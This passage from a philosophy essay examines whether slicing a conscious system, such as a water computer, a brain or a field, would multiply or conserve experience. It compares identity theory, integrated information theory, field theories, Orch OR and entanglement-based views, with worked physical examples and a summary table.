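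Slicing is reversible, so if cutting a system in half halves the total under the square rule, rejoining the halves doubles it. This isn't a consciousness-multiplying exploit as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy define it, since the number of conscious entities falls, but it would let someone double the amount of suffering by pulling out the sheet between the halves. Only a measure exactly proportional to energy prevents gains from both slicing and joining.

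Energy alone is a poor measure of consciousness. Brain waves in deep sleep are often several times as tall as waking ones, and a wave four times as tall has 16 times the energy. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy therefore refer to a field's energy and configuration together. In the simplest version of this idea, the field's pattern determines what the experience is like, and its energy determines how much experience there is.

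### Milder pain, less pain and fewer sufferers

"Half as much consciousness" can mean several things. Suppose a system feels a pain of 8 out of 10, and someone slices the system in half.

- If the intensity falls, there are two subjects with milder pains, perhaps at 4 each.
- If the quantity falls, each half has 0.5 of a pain that still feels like an 8, as in Bostrom's account of fractional experience.
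- If the number of subjects fails to double, only one half is conscious after the cut, or neither is.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy write both of a lower "volume" of consciousness and of less intense qualia, so they don't clearly choose between quantity and intensity, which can change separately. A partition down the middle of a hot bath leaves half the heat on each side but doesn't change the temperature. A field's total energy behaves like the heat, while its strength at each place behaves like the temperature. If a clean cut leaves the field equally strong on each side, there is no obvious reason for the pain to feel milder. Measuring by energy therefore suggests a lower quantity of pain, and two halves of a pain that feels unchanged are what Bostrom means by fractional qualia.

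In an appendix, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy say that physicalist theories with the features they recommend could ease worries about both fractional qualia and exploits. On this reading, such a theory avoids the exploit by accepting fractional qualia.

### Brains and living bodies

An identity theorist says that pain is a kind of neural process but gives no rule for how much pain a process contains. Imagine a brain in which every neuron has a twin that receives the same signals and fires in step with it. A surgeon separates the twins, producing two ordinary brains. If each brain contains the neural process that is pain, the identity theorist should count two pains. If the original brain counted as having one, the number has doubled even though no tissue was added. A functionalist who counts running copies gets the same result.

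The identity theorist could avoid this by counting neurons. The original brain would then have had twice as much pain as an ordinary brain, although it felt the same. But this rule is an addition to the theory, since identifying pain with a neural process doesn't imply that twice the tissue means twice the pain.

Slicing the neurons themselves would give a different result. A neuron's membrane contains ion channels, tiny pores that open and close partly at random. The relative size of random fluctuations across $N$ independent channels is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the number of channels makes the relative fluctuations about 41% larger. Slicing real neurons would therefore tend to make them less reliable, as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy expect. On Bostrom's account, lower reliability would reduce the quantity of experience a little, but the account doesn't imply that the quantity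 would halve.

Planarian flatworms are a rough natural case of slicing for theories that tie consciousness to life. If a planarian is cut in two, each piece can regrow a complete body, including a brain. The pieces can do this without food by reshaping the tissue they have, so one worm becomes two smaller worms with no added matter. If planarians feel anything, there are now two subjects. The worms are not in identical states and take days to regrow, so this isn't a consciousness-multiplying exploit. But each small worm is fully alive, so anyone who ties consciousness to life needs a further reason to say that each has only half as much consciousness as the original.

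### Full-sized minds in integrated information theory

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy claim that, under integrated information theory, slicing a suitable arrangement of water gates produces two subjects, each with the same $\Phi$ as the original. The theory's mathematics supports this claim if the gates count as units both before and after the cut, because each half of the machine then moves between states with the same probabilities as the whole did, and the calculation doesn't depend on the amount of water. For example, slicing lengthwise through both of the units that copy each other produces two pairs, each with an integrated information of 2, the same as the original.

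The exclusion rule doesn't prevent this, because the two halves don't overlap. It does exclude the third mind that Pruss thought functionalists must attribute to the two halves together, because neither half affects the other and so the pair has no integrated information as a whole.

The theory's rules for choosing units offer a better reply. Findlay and colleagues calculated that their 117-unit computer breaks up into 24 small wholes. Slicing a version built out of water would produce 48 very simple subjects in place of 24, and there would be no humanlike mind to duplicate. A supporter could also argue that the proper units of the uncut machine are thinner layers of water that influence one another. The uncut machine's causal structure would then differ from that of either half, so neither half would be a copy of it.

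This second reply depends on how the water mixes, which someone would have to work out for each design. Neither reply applies to a machine whose full-depth gates qualify as units and are connected in the right way, perhaps one of the brain-like computers that Marshall and colleagues don't rule out. If slicing such a computer left two copies with the original causal structure, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's claim would be correct.

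### Cutting a field

Field theorists don't all measure consciousness by energy. Mostyn Jones does identify it with the energy of electromagnetic fields, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy read him as saying that consciousness increases continuously as these fields combine. McFadden emphasizes information, which a cut doesn't divide so neatly. The amount of information that a noisy signal can carry is proportional to

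$$\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right),$$

where $S$ is the power of the signal and $N$ is the power of the noise. If the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise, this is about 9.97. At half the signal power it is about 8.97, so two halves have a total of about 17.9, a rise of 80%. A theory that measured consciousness in this way would fail the condition $f(E) \geq 2f(E/2)$, much as a functionalist theory does.

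Even energy needs some care. The energy at any point in a field is proportional to the square of the field's strength. If two sources produce fields $\mathbf{F}_1$ and $\mathbf{F}_2$, then

$$|\mathbf{F}_1 + \mathbf{F}_2|^2 = |\mathbf{F}_1|^2 + |\mathbf{F}_2|^2 + 2\,\mathbf{F}_1\cdot\mathbf{F}_2.$$

Suppose each field has a strength of 1. The combined energy is 4 where the fields point the same way and 0 where they point in opposite directions. In both cases, separating the sources leaves a total of 1 + 1 = 2. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy say that slicing must leave each part with less energy than the whole. That is true if the cut divides a region of space, but it can be false if the cut separates sources whose fields had cancelled. The extra energy would have to come from somewhere, such as the work of pulling the sources apart, so an energy theorist can still say that extra experience requires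 added energy.

Some fields may be impossible to copy by cutting. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite Steven Lehar, who compares experience to the patterns that sand forms on a vibrating metal plate. If you cut the plate across the middle, each half vibrates in new patterns, so neither is a copy of the original. But if you split the plate through its thickness into two thinner plates of the same shape, each can form the original patterns, at half the frequency. This supports Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's suggestion that the halves might run more slowly, but it also shows that cutting in the right direction can copy some field-like patterns.

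In a later essay, Gómez-Emilsson argues that nobody can slice a closed pocket of a field into two copies. Pushing a barrier through a vortex, he says, either destroys the vortex or changes the field's topology, which takes energy and doesn't produce two copies of the original. But the result depends on where the barrier goes. If someone slides a thin horizontal sheet across the middle of a deep tank of water circling a vertical axis, the water above and below the sheet keeps circling until friction slows it. A loop around the axis has the same winding number (the number of times the direction of flow turns along the loop) in each half. The tank then contains two vortices, each with about half the original energy.

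The tank doesn't show that a conscious pocket would have such a direction, since the pocket's internal structure might vary in every direction. But a closed boundary isn't enough to prevent copying. Requiring energy to make a copy isn't enough either, because pushing sheets into a water computer also takes energy. Gómez-Emilsson would need to show that the energy required increases with the amount of new experience. He admits that nobody has yet identified the right structures in brains or shown that they vary with the unity of experience.

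### Cutting a quantum state

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy mention Orch OR but don't apply the slicing problem to it. Under the theory's collapse rule, replacing one superposition with two half-sized ones would leave the total number of moments of experience per second roughly unchanged, because the theory estimates that halving the number of tubulins roughly doubles the time to collapse. Suppose $2 \times 10^{10}$ tubulins collapse together every 25 milliseconds, which makes 40 moments per second. If someone prepared two separate superpositions with half as many tubulins each, each would take 50 milliseconds to collapse. Each would have 20 moments per second, for a total of 40.

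The number of moments is conserved, but this doesn't determine how much experience each contains. Total experience is conserved if a collapse of half the size brings a full moment of experience, but falls if it brings less.

Entanglement provides a stronger answer, because it rules out copying by cutting. On Pearce's view, a unified subject is an entangled state. If the front and back of a system aren't entangled, each already has its own quantum state, so there were two subjects before any cut. If they are entangled, neither has a complete state of its own, and moving them apart doesn't change that. Breaking the entanglement destroys the joint state, so it can't leave two copies of it. Someone could still prepare two identical systems from scratch, but that wouldn't be a case of slicing one system into two.

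Nobody has shown that entanglement in the brain has the right extent or duration to explain a unified experience, which weakens this answer. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy raise this issue about Barkai's proposal, which bases consciousness on entanglement before collapse.

Few of these theorists discuss slicing themselves, so most of the verdicts below are inferences from what their theories imply.

| Theory | Could a cut leave two working copies? | Subjects afterwards | Experience in each |
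|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | yes, if the brain has duplicate neurons | two | full, unless the theorist adds a measure |
| Life-based theories | roughly, as with flatworms | two, if the organism is conscious | not specified |
| Integrated information theory | yes, if the gates count as units | two | full |
| Field energy | yes, if the pattern has a direction along which it repeats | two | half, if proportional to energy |
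| Field information | yes, under the same condition | two | more than half |
| Closed pockets | uncertain | none, one or two | depends on the measure |
| Orch OR | only by preparing each half afresh | two | half as many moments |
| Entanglement | no | no more than before | no copy of the original |

### Amounts that nobody can report

If each half of a sliced system does what the whole did, both halves will report a pain of intensity 8. If only the quantity of pain has fallen, their reports are accurate, but each has only half a pain and cannot tell. If the intensity has fallen, their reports are wrong in the way Joe's would be if his qualia faded. A physicalist who wants experience to be conserved must therefore accept either fractional qualia or the kind of mistake that Chalmers finds implausible.

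The physicalist might say that a smaller amount of experience would show up in behaviour. A weaker field has less effect on when neurons fire, so the halves might complain less. But then the halves would no longer be functional duplicates of the whole, so a functionalist would also expect their experience to differ.

A better reply is that we can have good reason to believe in amounts we can't check directly. If a field theory correctly predicted which patients were conscious under anaesthesia and how intense their experiences were, we would have some reason to trust what it implied about sliced brains. A physical theory also offers a natural unit. Half the energy in a field is a definite number of joules, but when Bostrom's unreliable computer produces 0.85 of an experience, it is unclear what the 0.85 measures.

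This reply makes fractional experience more acceptable but doesn't remove it. The unit also doesn't determine whether the quantity of experience is given by $E$, $E^2$ or $\sqrt{E}$. Experiments could show how energy varies with the intensity that people report, but those reports couldn't determine which function is right, because people would give the same reports whatever the quantity was.

A physicalist can avoid fractional experiences by saying that each half has a full experience. This is coherent, but it doubles the number of full experiences without adding any matter, which the appeal to energy was supposed to prevent.

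### Boundaries that close all at once

Closed boundaries are supposed to avoid fractional subjects. Gómez-Emilsson says of a ring of field lines that "either the loop closes or it doesn't", so the number of pockets is always a whole number. But if a tiny change in the field can close a loop, it can also create a subject. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy had cited Chalmers's complaint about this kind of jump as a reason to worry about functionalism.

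Integrated information theory has the same problem. As someone slides a sheet into a conscious machine, the connection between the halves weakens until each half has more integrated information than the whole, and one subject becomes two. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out in their 2023 paper that this change may have no effects. A system can stop being a subject because another system now has more integrated information, yet go on behaving in the same way.

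The physicalist's best reply is that the number of subjects can jump while the amount of experience changes smoothly. Think of field lines as the contours on a map. A plain hillside has no closed contours, but if the ground slowly sags, a hollow appears, and the contours around its lowest point are closed. In the landscape

$$h(x,y) = \frac{y^2}{2} + \frac{x^3}{3} - \mu x,$$

there are no closed contours while $\mu$ is zero or negative. When $\mu$ is positive, closed contours fill a region whose area is proportional to $\mu^{5/4}$, so the region starts at zero size and grows smoothly. If the amount of experience depends on the energy inside a pocket, a new subject begins with almost none.

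This works when a pocket forms but less well when a large pocket divides. Suppose a pocket encloses the sight of a ball and the sound of a crowd, then pinches into two. The total energy need not jump, but a subject who both saw and heard is suddenly replaced by two, one who only sees and one who only hears.

Gómez-Emilsson can answer that physics already contains abrupt changes, such as the reconnection of magnetic field lines that causes solar flares. Chalmers objected to jumps unlike any others in nature, and this one would have precedents. But a solar flare releases its energy over minutes or hours, and the abrupt change is in how the field lines connect. Likewise, the water in the water computer abruptly stops being one connected body when the sheet seals the last gap. If a sudden change in how things connect is acceptable for a field, functionalists can appeal to one too.

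*Costs of embodiment* presents an argument that the boundaries of experience must be sharp. If sensation A belongs to the same experience as B, and B to the same experience as C, then A must belong to the same experience as C, so nothing can be only partly inside an experience. Schwitzgebel and Nelson question the premise by imagining two alien brains that share a million experiences. A green dot on the left belongs to only one brain's experience, and a red dot on the right belongs to only the other's. Each dot belongs with the million shared experiences but not with the other dot. This seems more like one slightly disunified subject than two separate ones. We can't picture having such an experience, but they reply that we would be trying to picture it as unified when it isn't.

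If they are right, field theorists can accept gradual boundaries instead of sharp ones, which removes the jump. Field theorists must then also accept, as functionalists can, that there may be no definite whole number of subjects. Theorists who appeal to entanglement face the same choice, because entanglement comes in degrees. Two particles in an equal superposition of "both up" and "both down" have one unit of entanglement, but if the probabilities are 99.9% and 0.1%, they have about 0.011 units. The theorist must either treat any entanglement as enough for a single subject, which would make subjects enormous, or choose a cutoff.

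### Functionalists with a measure of their own

A functionalist could adopt the conservation answer, on which the computation determines what an experience is like and the energy or mass of the machine determines how much of it there is. Slicing a water computer 512 ways would then give 512 experiences, each with 1/512 of the original amount. The view would still be substrate-neutral, because a joule would count equally in water, silicon or neurons. It would also be consistent with the claim that systems running the same algorithm have the same experience, if "same" refers only to what the experience is like.

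Not every functionalist measure would help. Schwitzgebel and Nelson consider a global workspace that supports no subject at size 1,000, exactly one at size 2,000, and a fraction of one in between. Slicing a water computer leaves each half with a workspace of the original size, so there would still be two full subjects by this measure. Bostrom's measure depends on how reliable the components are, and signal strength plays no computational role in his divided wire. To keep the total amount of consciousness the same after slicing, the functionalist has to count something that makes no difference to the computation.

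Measuring the amount of experience by energy has strange results. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If a computer used 20 megawatts to run the same mind at the same speed, it would have a million times as much of every pain. Engineers could reduce suffering by making the chips more efficient, although nobody would feel any better. Many functionalists would rather accept that minds multiply. But the energy measure has similar results for field theorists. If one person's brain had a field 10% stronger than another's and otherwise identical, the field would have 21% more energy, and that person would have 1.21 headaches for each one the other had.

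Field theorists can reply that they have a reason to count energy and functionalists don't. If experience is a field, then a stronger or larger field is more experience, just as two litres of water are more water than one. For a functionalist, the extra energy only drives the same computation, so counting it looks like an ad hoc way to avoid the exploit. The reply is fair, but it needs independent evidence that experience is a field, which the slicing problem doesn't provide.
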